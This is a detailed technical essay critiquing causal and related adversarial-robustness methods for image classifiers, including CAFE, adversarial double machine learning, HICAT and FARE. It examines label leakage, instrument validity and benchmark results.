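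These details offer some support for the natural base. The comb appeared where the flowers had been, so CF seems to have kept some of the original scene instead of replacing it with a generic hen, as one would expect from adding a change to F_natural. But the pictures do not show how much of this is due to the formula, because none of them shows g(F_adv), the version without a natural base. F_adv also comes from a picture with red flowers in the same place, so g(F_adv) might have kept them too.

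A recognizable hen is not good evidence that CF is a natural state either. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to give recognizable pictures whenever someone optimizes an image for a class, and a visualization can differ from the state it is meant to display. The hen and langur show which class the altered features favour, but the accuracy results had already shown this for the whole dataset, and these are a few selected examples.

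### What the penalty changed

The paper's main ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, concerns the penalty on g. Kim and colleagues trained VGG-16 versions of the game with and without it on two datasets, then calculated an imbalance ratio for h's predictions:

imbalance ratio = (predictions for the least predicted class) / (predictions for the most predicted class)

If h predicts "truck" for 2,000 pictures, "cat" for 200, and every other class for some number in between, the ratio is 200/2,000, or 0.1. Perfectly balanced predictions give a ratio of 1, so a higher ratio is better, despite the name. The penalty raised the ratio considerably on both datasets. It also reduced the average and median Rademacher distance, a second measure that reflects the gap between the moment estimated from the data and the ideal one.

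Although the penalty acts only on averages, it probably helped by making g less likely to push most pictures in the same direction, for instance towards "truck". Such a shared shift is probably the easiest way for g to succeed, but it changes the average of g(Z), which the penalty restricts. Without the penalty, h would receive mostly similar changes and might return a narrow range of answers.

The formula contains the natural base, F_natural, with or without the penalty, so the ablation runs with unbalanced predictions also included it. Keeping F_natural was evidently not enough to prevent the bias that worried Kim and colleagues. The ratio is also a poor measure of whether the states are realistic. A model could have a perfect ratio while calling every cat a dog and every dog a cat, or while reaching the right balance through impossible states.

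### What the natural base can and cannot guarantee

As explained earlier, neither the natural base nor the penalty limits how much an individual picture's features can change, so g can produce unreachable states. This objection follows from the published formula and doesn't show that g produced such states in practice. A small network trained by gradient descent may never find large changes that cancel out across the dataset. Adding g's output to F_natural also gives training a sensible starting point, because an output near zero leaves the picture's own features almost intact. If g(F_adv) were used alone, an output near zero would erase them. The natural base may therefore keep states more realistic in practice, though it doesn't guarantee this.

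Testing this would require training g with each formula, F_natural + g(Z) and g(F_adv), and making the two versions equally damaging, because a weaker g would stay closer to real pictures whichever formula it used. For each altered state, one could then search for the permitted picture whose activations come closest and record the remaining distance. If the natural base helps, that distance should be smaller for F_natural + g(Z).

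### Relevance, exclusion and unconfoundedness

Kim and colleagues offer three measurements to support their claim that Z meets the conditions for an instrument. The table gives the network's accuracy on F_adv, its accuracy on Z alone, and the correlation between Z and F_adv. WideResNet is a larger relative of ResNet-18, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on F_adv | Accuracy on Z alone | Correlation of Z and F_adv |
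|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| VGG-16 | SVHN | 52.1% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 55.4% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 24.2% | 0.0% | 0.7 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 56.7% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 25.5% | 0.0% | 0.8 |

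The objections below are inferences from this table and the definitions in the paper, not published findings about the method.

**Relevance.** The correlation is meant to show that the instrument affects the treatment. But F_adv is defined as F_natural + Z, so some correlation is built in. If Z and F_natural were unrelated, with standard deviations σ_Z and σ_N, the correlation between Z and F_adv would be

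ρ = σ_Z / √(σ_Z² + σ_N²)

Random numbers with the same spread as F_natural would give a correlation of 0.71, about the lowest value in the table. A correlation of 0.9 would require Z to vary about twice as much as the natural features, unless the two are positively correlated. That would be a surprisingly large change for an attack of 8/255, and it would mean the natural features contribute less to the variation in F_adv than Z does.

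Kim and colleagues can fairly reply that relevance requires only that Z affect F_adv, which it does by definition. In that case the correlation doesn't strengthen the case for using Z as an instrument, though relevance was never the condition in doubt.

The **exclusion** condition requires that Z affect the outcome only through F_adv. Kim and colleagues cite the 0.0% accuracy to argue that Z has no useful information for the prediction without the natural features. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so predictions made without any information about the label would be right about 10% of the time. That is about 1,000 of 10,000 pictures, whereas a score that rounds to 0.0% means fewer than five. The network almost never predicts the true class, which is possible only if Z carries information about that class.

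Identifying one class out of ten takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and ruling one out provides only log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. This is a minimum, because h receives all of the thousands of activations in Z, whereas the rest of the network reduces them to one class name.

The exclusion condition has a good defence if the outcome is the network's own prediction, because everything the later layers receive from an attacked picture passes through F_adv, so Z has no other route to that prediction. But the game's target is the true label, which the attacker also uses to make Z, so the outcome helps determine the instrument. In the college example, this would be like a planner looking up each child's future earnings before deciding how far from a college the family should live.

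**Unconfoundedness** requires the instrument to be unrelated to the error in the outcome. Kim and colleagues treat adversarial training as an attempt to make the error independent of Z, and they take the accuracy on F_adv as a sign that it succeeded. But a network can have reasonable accuracy while Z strongly predicts its errors. Suppose half the pictures have small Z and half have large Z, and the network is right on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 45%, close to VGG-16's 44.8% on CIFAR-10.

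Perfect adversarial training would remove this problem, since a network that is always right has no errors for Z to predict. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, describes such an ideal more explicitly. It relates its condition on the errors to training with unlimited data, and adopts a milder assumption for practical use. The networks in the table are far from this ideal, as they get between 43% and 79% of attacked pictures wrong.

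### Does the effect have to be the same for every picture?

Even a valid instrument shows the effect only for the people it influences. If the instrument is distance to a college, we learn what an extra year of schooling was worth only to people whose schooling depended on distance. It may have been worth more or less to everyone else. Economists sometimes assume the effect is the same for everyone. Kim and colleagues make a similar homogeneity assumption, that robustness stays high for every picture no matter how its natural features vary.

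Lee and colleagues found large differences between classes in the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The pattern was similar across several architectures and defences, and some classes remained much more vulnerable than others even with advanced ones. This makes an average over the whole dataset less convincing, but it does not refute the assumption, because they measured ordinary predictions under attack, and h might repair weak and strong classes equally well. Measuring accuracy for AC within each class would test the assumption more directly.

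Their new method also drops the instrument. It treats the perturbation t as the treatment and the clean picture x as an observed influence on both the perturbation and the outcome y. In its simplest form, double machine learning assumes

y = a(x) + θt + u

t = b(x) + v

Here a and b are functions to be learned, u and v are errors, and θ is the effect of the perturbation. The researcher fits a and b on one part of the data and estimates θ on another, then swaps the parts and averages the two estimates. This separation prevents chance patterns in the data used to fit a and b from biasing the estimate of θ.

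Economists need an instrument when they cannot observe the confounder, such as ability in the college study. In an attack on a classifier, the most obvious influence on both the perturbation and the prediction is the picture itself, which the researcher can observe. Kim and colleagues assume that other, unknown confounders remain, but they do not identify one that their instrument removes.

### How h could obtain the label from Z

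The cat-and-dog network, which answers "cat" when the first activation is larger and "dog" when the second is, shows how leakage could work. For the photograph of a cat, Z was (−1, 2), which on its own gives "dog". If the attack changes the features of a dog photograph from their natural values of (1, 3) to (3, 2), Z is (2, −1), which on its own gives "cat". The network's accuracy on Z alone is therefore 0%, but reversing its answers gives the correct label for both photographs.

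A very simple h could exploit this by returning −Z. For the cat, AC would be (3, 1) − (−1, 2) = (4, −1), a clearer "cat" than the natural features gave. The same h would also correct mistakes on clean pictures. Suppose another cat has natural features (1, 2), which the network misclassifies as "dog". An attacker who knows the true label still pushes away from "cat", so Z might again be (−1, 2), and subtracting it gives (2, 0), which is "cat". The correction comes from reversing a change made by someone who knew the true label, not from finding a feature of the cat that survived the attack.

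The two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues use for their theory makes the point more general. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, with averages at μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ that describes the clouds' shape. The best classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w = Σ⁻¹μ. If an attacker with label y = ±1 can add a perturbation of length ε, the one that most reduces the score for the right class is

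δ = −ε y w / ‖w‖

Every example of one class receives the same perturbation, and every example of the other receives its opposite, so δ alone determines the label. Adversarial training may change w, but δ still depends on y.

Deep networks are nonlinear, and their perturbations also depend on the image, so a real Z will predict the label less reliably. The game may also hide some of the information about the label, because g gains when h fails and h trains only on g's output. AC bypasses g and gives h the original Z. Its higher accuracy is consistent with the leakage explanation, but also with Kim and colleagues' explanation that AC does better because it uses Z directly instead of a worst-case version.

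### Label leaking in adversarial training

Published work on other methods shows that a network can benefit from label information in a perturbation even when it receives only the attacked picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes an ImageNet classifier trained and tested on FGSM attacks that used the true label. The classifier scored 76.6% on clean pictures but 86.2% to 88.7% on attacked ones. The paper's explanation is that the perturbation leaked the label, since an attack should not make pictures easier to classify. A comparison without label leaking gave 77.3% on clean pictures and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The paper recommends using the network's most likely prediction instead of the true label.

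There is some dispute about the cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack did not have the true label, and argues that it is a natural result of adversarial training. For small perturbations, moving a picture in a direction that should have increased the loss slightly reduced it. If this explanation is right, higher accuracy on attacked pictures does not prove that a network has decoded the label. The same caution applies to the high accuracy of AC.

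The 0.0% accuracy on Z alone is harder to explain if the attack didn't use the true label. VGG-16 misclassifies 21.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and pushing away from those wrong answers would sometimes have meant pushing towards the right one, so accuracy on Z alone would probably have been above zero.

Kim and colleagues could reply that label leaking is mainly a problem for one-step attacks, whereas their main results include PGD. Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, also prevented it in one-step training by starting the attack from a random point and aiming it at the most confusing wrong class. These are reasonable answers for a classifier that has to extract the label from an attacked picture, but h has an easier task because its input is the difference between the attacked and clean features, which leaves only the attacker's change.

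### The relabelling experiments

The most striking evidence that perturbations contain class information comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a target class for each training picture, changed the picture slightly until an undefended network assigned it to that class, and gave it the target label. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled, since a picture of a dog may have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and labels and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

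In one version, the target class was random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all pictures from class 1 were labeled class 2, and so on. The fixed version is harder because the visible object is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned to recognize dogs by their shape would label them all as the next class.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
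|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Both networks did far better than chance, although only the perturbations usefully linked the training pictures to their new labels. A little of the accuracy with random targets may come from visible features, because a perturbation can also strengthen these slightly. This effect can't explain the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets, where visible features were misleading. The result also doesn't seem specific to one test set, since the two networks scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs.

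However, these perturbations came from an undefended network, and Kim and colleagues study adversarially trained ones. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed ones. The network trained with fixed targets had mostly learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels. It scored 65.5% when the test labels were shifted in the same way as the training labels, compared with 16.2% when the perturbations came from an undefended network.

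This is the best published reply to the leakage objection. Small perturbations made against a robust network seem to contain few patterns that help another network recognize ordinary photographs. But h only has to find which class a particular attack pushed away from, using the features of the network under attack, so it doesn't need such patterns. In the two-class model, δ reveals the label perfectly for a robust classifier too. The low figures weaken the case that Z contains generally useful class features, but they don't show how much h can learn about the label from Z.

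### Separating the natural features from the label

Two changes to the original experiment could settle much of this. The first is to make Z with an attack that uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* recommends for testing robustness. Z would then reveal at most what the network already predicted for the clean picture. If AC still scored well above clean accuracy, h would have to be doing something more useful than recovering the label used in the attack.

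The second test combines h(Z) from one picture with the natural features of another. Suppose h returns (1, −0.5) for the cat's Z, and we add this to the dog's natural features, (1, 3). The result is (2, 2.5), which is still "dog", so the natural features determined the answer. If h had returned (4, −2), the result would be (5, 1), or "cat", and the label information in Z would have overridden the natural features. Repeating this over many pairs would show how often the natural features determine the answer and how often Z does.

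Finding that it mostly follows Z would undermine the name "causal feature", but it would not make the recovered features useless. Anyone training a classifier already has the labels and may use them. F_natural + h(Z) could be a good training target because it represents the right class more clearly than F_natural does, if the network can produce something like it from a real picture.

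## Turning hidden features back into images and using them in training

Computing h's input, Z, requires both the clean picture and the attacked one, so Kim and colleagues cannot build h into a working classifier and use it only to prepare training material. For each training picture, they search for a slightly changed image that gives nearly the same class probabilities as the recovered feature F_natural + h(Z). They then train a new network to give similar probabilities when the training picture is attacked.

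This raised robust accuracy in every combination of network, dataset and defence they tried, by 1.4 points on average. But a much simpler method without a causal model might produce the same improvement.

### Causal inversion

The recovered feature (AC, or F_AC in the formulas) may be unreachable, so causal inversion looks for a picture with the same effect on the output:

δ_causal = the δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ γ that minimizes KL( f_l+(F_AC) ‖ f(X + δ) )

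The result is the picture X_causal = X + δ_causal, and γ is the pixel limit. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero only when p and q agree on every class, but the hidden features can still differ when the outputs agree. Suppose the cat-and-dog network uses softmax to compute its probabilities from the difference between its two activations. The recovered feature (3.5, 0.5) has a difference of 3, which gives "cat" a probability of 95%. A picture with features (4.2, 1.2) has the same difference, so the divergence is zero even though neither activation matches.

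In real networks, far more hidden states can share the same output, because the layer has thousands of activations while the output for CIFAR-10 has only ten probabilities. Kim and colleagues write F_AC = f_l(X_causal), but their search does not establish that equality. It would also have to compare activations, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they built their robust training set.

Inversion guarantees that the new state is reachable, because X_causal produces it. If the change from h led to (2.5, −0.5), no picture could produce that state at a layer without negative values, but a picture with features (3.5, 0.5) would give the same probabilities. The natural base and the penalty on g could not rule out impossible states. In inversion, the pixel limit rules them out, and the original picture replaces F_natural as the reference. If no permitted picture gives the desired probabilities, the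 search returns the closest one it can find.

Inversion also looks a lot like an adversarial attack run backwards. If F_AC gives the true class y a probability of 1, every other term in the sum disappears and

KL( f_l+(F_AC) ‖ f(X + δ) ) = −log q_y

where q_y is the probability of the true class for the changed picture. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the search simply makes the picture easier to classify, and anyone with the label could do the same without h. F_AC will rarely reach a probability of exactly 1, but h's training pushes it in that direction.

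### The CAFE training loss

Kim and colleagues call their training method CAFE, for "causal features". It adds one term to the loss of an existing defence:

min over f of E[ max over permitted perturbations of L_defence + KL( f_l+(F̂_AC) ‖ f_l+(F_adv) ) ]

F̂_AC is the reachable version of the causal feature, f_l(X_causal). Passing it through the rest of the network gives f(X_causal), and passing F_adv through gives f(X_adv), so the new term is the same as

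KL( f(X_causal) ‖ f(X_adv) )

No hidden features remain in it. Their only role is to determine which picture serves as X_causal. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train g and h against each other on an adversarially trained network.
2. For each training picture, compute Z and F_AC, then search for X_causal.
3. Start training a network from scratch, attacking each batch of pictures with ten steps of PGD.
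4. Add the KL term to the defence's usual loss and update the network's parameters.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 120 passes through the data.

If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 95% for X_causal but only 27% for the attacked picture, the KL term is about 1.06. Once the probability for the attacked picture rises to 80%, the term falls to about 0.09. After training, the network classifies single pictures normally, without g, h or any search.

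### Results on three datasets

The experiments used the CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet datasets and the VGG-16, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 networks. Kim and colleagues added CAFE to standard adversarial training and to four refinements of it. TRADES trains on clean pictures and uses a KL term to keep predictions on attacked pictures close to those on clean ones. MART gives more weight to pictures that the network misclassifies, AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures, and HELP trains on additional "helper" pictures. The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW∞, AutoAttack, and AutoAttack's two versions of PGD run separately. They could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet.

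The table gives the results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | AutoAttack, without CAFE | AutoAttack, with CAFE | Clean, without CAFE | Clean, with CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.6% | 49.5% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| TRADES | 49.0% | 50.1% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| MART | 48.0% | 49.3% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| AWP | 50.1% | 51.1% | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| HELP | 50.3% | 51.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |

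Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations of dataset, network and defence, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. Accuracy on clean pictures fell in 32 of them, including all nine with TRADES. On the wide network with TRADES, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 2.6 points on clean pictures and rose by 1.1 points under attack, which many users would consider a bad trade.

The results don't include a measure of how much each figure varies between training runs. A gain of 1 point is only 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, so any one of the smaller gains could be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain gains in all 45 comparisons, even though they share test pictures and are not independent.

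CAFE's gains were often larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. With HELP on the wide network, it added 2.2 points under PGD and 1.0 under AutoAttack, and on VGG-16 it added 3.1 and 0.8. Part of the apparent improvement was resistance to one kind of attack, as with the latent-trained network of Kumari and colleagues.

### How strong were the baselines?

CAFE improved Kim and colleagues' networks, but they were still less robust than earlier networks trained without it. RobustBench lists the original WideResNet-34-10 models for TRADES and AWP at 53.08% and 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues' versions reached 50.1% and 51.1% with CAFE.

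A likely reason is robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then drops significantly as training continues. Early stopping avoids this drop by ending training near the peak. Lee and colleagues used it in their next paper and got 49.5% from a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. The corresponding network in the CAFE experiments scored 43.0%, or 46.2% with CAFE. The later paper also used a higher learning rate, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference.

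If CAFE works partly by reducing overfitting, its advantage would shrink against a baseline whose training had stopped at the right time.

### Soft labels and easier pictures

The KL term trains the network to match probabilities for all the classes, such as 95% "cat" and 5% "dog", while the ordinary loss uses only the label "cat". Training on the probabilities that a network produces is called distillation. These soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, and they can discourage overconfidence whatever their source.

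The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation well. Standard adversarial training, which has no KL term, gained the most from CAFE on all three networks. With CAFE it came close to TRADES alone, at 49.5% against 49.0% on the wide network, 46.2% against 46.1% on ResNet-18, and 42.7% against 41.8% on VGG-16. On SVHN, though, TRADES gained more than standard adversarial training, by 3.1 points against 1.2 on the wide network. Since TRADES already matches attacked pictures to clean ones, X_causal seems to be a better target than the clean picture.

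It may simply be easier to classify. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, had already proposed training with "inverse adversarial examples", made by running PGD in the direction that lowers the loss. They reasoned that a clean picture is a harmful target when the network misclassifies it. They ranked test pictures by how well networks classified them and found that, in an adversarially trained network, the harder half lost more accuracy as the attack grew stronger.

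Their training loss is

L(f(X_adv), y) + λ · KL( p ‖ f(X_adv) )

where p is the network's output for the easier picture, averaged over earlier passes once training has settled down, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. For standard adversarial training this has almost the same form as CAFE, but there is no instrument, test function or hypothesis model. It is also cheap, because all pictures in a class share one inverse perturbation, which the method updates with a single PGD step per batch. And if h does recover the label from Z, as the earlier analysis suggests it could, X_causal and an inverse adversarial example may be much the same thing.

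These explanations could be separated by training the same network with three different sources for the KL target: the clean picture, an inverse adversarial example and X_causal. All runs would use the same training schedule and KL weight, and the two altered pictures would have the same pixel limit and give the true class the same average probability. If training with X_causal still gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack over several runs, h would be contributing more than a picture that is easier to classify. Kim and colleagues' supplement includes an ablation of CAFE without inversion, but this tests a different part of the method.

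There seems to be no independent replication of CAFE. RobustBench has no entry for it, and the largest recent comparison of related methods, in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does not include it.

### Adversarial double machine learning

The 2023 follow-up by Lee and colleagues drops hidden features along with the instrument. It tries to reduce θ, the effect of a perturbation on the prediction, and counts only perturbations that actually fool the network. Reducing θ directly would require second-order gradients, which are very expensive for large networks, so the method uses an approximation built from ordinary losses. It splits each batch in two, applies an existing defence to one half, and adds this loss for the pictures in the other half that the attack fooled:

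τ · L(f(x + t), y) + L(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1

Here t is the perturbation and p is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class it chose. If p is 0.9, the weight τ is 0.11. If p is 0.4, τ is 1.5, more than 13 times as large. Training therefore gives more weight to attacks that narrowly succeeded. In practice this is adversarial training with a new way of weighting examples.

The reported gains are much larger than CAFE's. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.5% to 55.6% for standard adversarial training and from 54.0% to 59.7% for AWP, with higher clean accuracy in both cases. The 59.7% is surprisingly high, because the best network of about this size on RobustBench scores 58.50%, and its developers used 100 million synthetic images, whereas Lee and colleagues list no extra data. The result would be worth checking, since their method has no RobustBench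 entry.

Their ablation is also puzzling. Without splitting the batches, the ResNet-18 score fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, so most of the gain depended on the split. The usual reason for splitting, that it prevents bias, does not explain why it helped so much, because both halves update the same network at every step. Including perturbations that failed to fool the network lowered the score to 49.2%, eliminating the gain.

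### Later causal defences

More recent defences use the word "causal" in quite different senses. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) models how the label, the perturbation and other factors combine to produce a picture, then inverts that model to infer the label from the picture. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) detects attacks instead of resisting them. It removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and records how much each removal lowers the predicted class's probability. The pattern of these drops differs between attacked and clean pictures. Unlike h, the detector needs only the picture being tested, and the network needs no retraining.

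Luo and colleagues found that inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make them easier to classify, shifted a network's attention towards the background. They measured this on a subset of ImageNet by comparing the regions that influenced the network's decision with the outlines of the objects. They did not test CAFE, but if X_causal is mainly an image that is easier to classify, it could have the same problem, and its "causal" features would then include a good deal of background.

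Their 2025 method, DHAT, subtracts the class scores of the background alone from those of the easier picture before using the result as a target. This goes too far for some classes, since a snowplough is easier to recognize in snow. The 2026 version, HICAT, varies the subtraction from picture to picture:

target scores = scores of the easier picture − w · scores of its background

DHAT always sets w to 1, while HICAT uses a small network to predict w between 0 and 1. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 52.92% for Dong and colleagues' method, 54.48% for DHAT and 56.20% for HICAT. Clean accuracy also rose, at 83.20%, 86.10% and 87.44% in the same order.

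The score that trains HICAT's small network is less convincing than these results. It compares the true class's probability for the whole picture with its probability after noise replaces the object. If removing the object lowers the probability at all, the formula gives a value close to +1, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a supportive or neutral background. HICAT may work well, but this score does not distinguish a background that helps a great deal from one that contributes nothing.

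### The current state of CIFAR-10 robustness

HICAT's robust accuracy of 56.20% is almost the same as the 56.17% that RobustBench lists for the original 2020 AWP model, which has the same architecture, although HICAT's clean accuracy is about two points higher. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, AWP reached only 53.90%. Differences in training can evidently be as large as the gains these papers report, so comparisons within each paper are more informative than the absolute scores.

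CAFE's scores are no longer competitive. In April 2026, the best WideResNet-34-10 on RobustBench trained without extra or synthetic images scored 58.04%. The overall record was the 73.71% mentioned earlier, from a network that scored 93.68% on clean images. Another model, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual components reduces that to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

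## Other ways to keep natural activations as the reference

The worst-case feature game adds a learned change to the natural features, giving F_natural + g(Z). Natural activations can also serve as a reference for where a state should end up. Some methods train a network to return attacked activations to their clean values, while others keep altered states close to the region of natural ones. Latent adversarial training of language models usually requires only that the model keep its normal answers on clean inputs. These approaches preserve different things, and several allow altered states that no input could produce.

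### Random noise around the natural features

The method that Kim and colleagues used to sort robust from non-robust channels also starts from the natural features, but it adds random noise instead of the output of a trained network. The noisy state is

F_noisy = F_natural + σ · ε

Here ε is a set of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ contains a noise level for each channel. The network stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the noise levels for each picture to solve

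min over σ of [ −log p_y + β · D(σ) ]

where p_y is the probability of the true class at the noisy state, and β sets the weight of a penalty:

D(σ) = ½ Σ [ sₖ²/σₖ² + log(σₖ²/sₖ²) − 1 ]

In this formula, sₖ measures how much channel k normally varies. The penalty is zero when the noise in every channel matches that variation, and it grows as the noise gets larger or smaller. A channel whose noise has four times the normal variance adds 0.32 to the penalty, and one with a quarter of the normal variance adds 0.81. Natural activations therefore set both the centre of the noise and the size at which the penalty is zero.

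A channel counts as robust if its fitted noise variance, σₖ², exceeds T, the largest sₖ² of any channel. To test the robust channels, Kim and colleagues set all the others to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network.

Noisy states centred on F_natural can still be unnatural, because each channel receives independent noise. In the two-unit ReLU network, noise around the natural state (0.95, 0) could give the impossible state (0.95, 0.1).

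### Did the true label inflate the result?

Keeping only the robust channels, as described earlier, raised an adversarially trained VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 44.71% to 99.38%. The true label probably accounts for part of this gain, and the results without an attack suggest that this part is large.

The selection removed at least 99% of the network's mistakes on clean pictures, which contain no attack for a robust channel to resist. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same procedure raised a wide network's clean accuracy from 43.13% to 96.35%. Tolerance of noise alone seems unlikely to correct so many errors.

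The formula suggests how the label could do it. The penalty pulls each noise variance towards sₖ², which by definition never exceeds T. If a channel is above T at a minimum of the loss, more noise in that channel must be making the true class more likely, since otherwise reducing the noise would lower the loss. Noise could help in this way if the next operation replaces negative values with zero or takes the largest value in a small area, because either operation turns random noise into a higher average activation. A channel that favours "cat" would then add to the cat score. On this account the threshold selects channels that support the given label, which is a different property from tolerating noise. (If the optimization stops before it reaches a minimum, the starting noise levels could also put channels above the threshold.)

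Kim and colleagues also fitted the noise to pictures that PGD had successfully attacked. The non-robust channels alone then predicted the wrong class produced by the attack 93.43% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that non-robust features cause adversarial examples. The same result would be expected if the procedure put channels that favour the true class in one group and channels that favour the wrong class in the other.

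The sorting may still capture a real difference. An attack designed to strengthen the network's gradients through the non-robust channels reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 35.9% for the same attack through the robust channels. But this experiment used the same label-guided groups, and the grouping is also sensitive to β. In some networks, the supposedly robust channels became the less accurate group when β exceeded 5.

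A useful control would fit the noise using a deliberately wrong label. If the resulting "robust" channels predicted the wrong label almost as reliably as they now predict the right one, the 99.38% would mainly reflect the label given to the selection procedure. Until someone runs this test, the figure is better read as the accuracy achievable when the correct label is already known.

### Clean embeddings as a training target

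A training target can use natural activations without the label. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives a photograph of a dog an embedding similar to that of the words "a photo of a dog". It can sort pictures into classes it wasn't trained to recognize by comparing each picture's embedding with those of the class names. Many systems that answer questions about pictures also use CLIP's image encoder, so they share its vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

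Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune the image encoder so that an attacked picture keeps the embedding of the clean one. Their method, FARE, minimizes

L(x) = max over permitted z of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Here z is an attacked version of the picture x, φ is the encoder in training, and φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original encoder. If the original embedding is (3, 1) and the worst attack moves it to (2, 3), the loss is 1² + 2² = 5. If training moves the attacked embedding to (2.9, 1.2), the loss falls to 0.05.

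Every attacked embedding in this training comes from a real, permitted image, so unreachable states cannot arise. The attack searches for the largest change in the embedding without access to the label, so it cannot leak the label as Z might in the worst-case feature game.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping embeddings close preserves CLIP's classifications. For any text embedding t,

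| cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ_orig(x), t) | ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / ‖φ_orig(x)‖

where cos is the similarity score that CLIP uses to compare a picture with a class name. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, no score can change by more than 0.1. A class that led by more than 0.2 would therefore still win.

The main alternative, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels to train the encoder against attacks. Its loss depends only on the angle between embeddings, so their lengths can change freely. This does not matter for classification, but systems that use the full embedding may work badly as a result. The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method used for training. The limits in the first column are those used in training.

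| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE leads TeCoA mostly in clean accuracy, by about 7 points. Its robustness is similar to TeCoA's when both train at the larger limit, but clearly worse against the stronger attack when both train at the smaller limit. On ImageNet, where TeCoA trained with labels, its accuracy at 4/255 was 44.3%, compared with 33.3% for FARE.

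Preserving the embedding is most valuable when other software depends on it. Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoder into LLaVA, a system that describes pictures and answers questions about them, without retraining the rest of the system. They tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures for each. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that limit. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

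### Copying the reference model's faults

A perfect match to the original encoder would also preserve its mistakes. If φ_orig puts a photograph of a cat among the dogs, an encoder with a FARE loss of zero would put every permitted version of it there too. Its robust accuracy could equal the original's clean accuracy but not exceed it. Dong and colleagues made their target pictures easier to classify for much the same reason.

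PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, shows that a model's accuracy can stay stable under attack even when the model does only about as well as guessing. It contains images of tissue in two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. The original CLIP scores 52.0%. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack.

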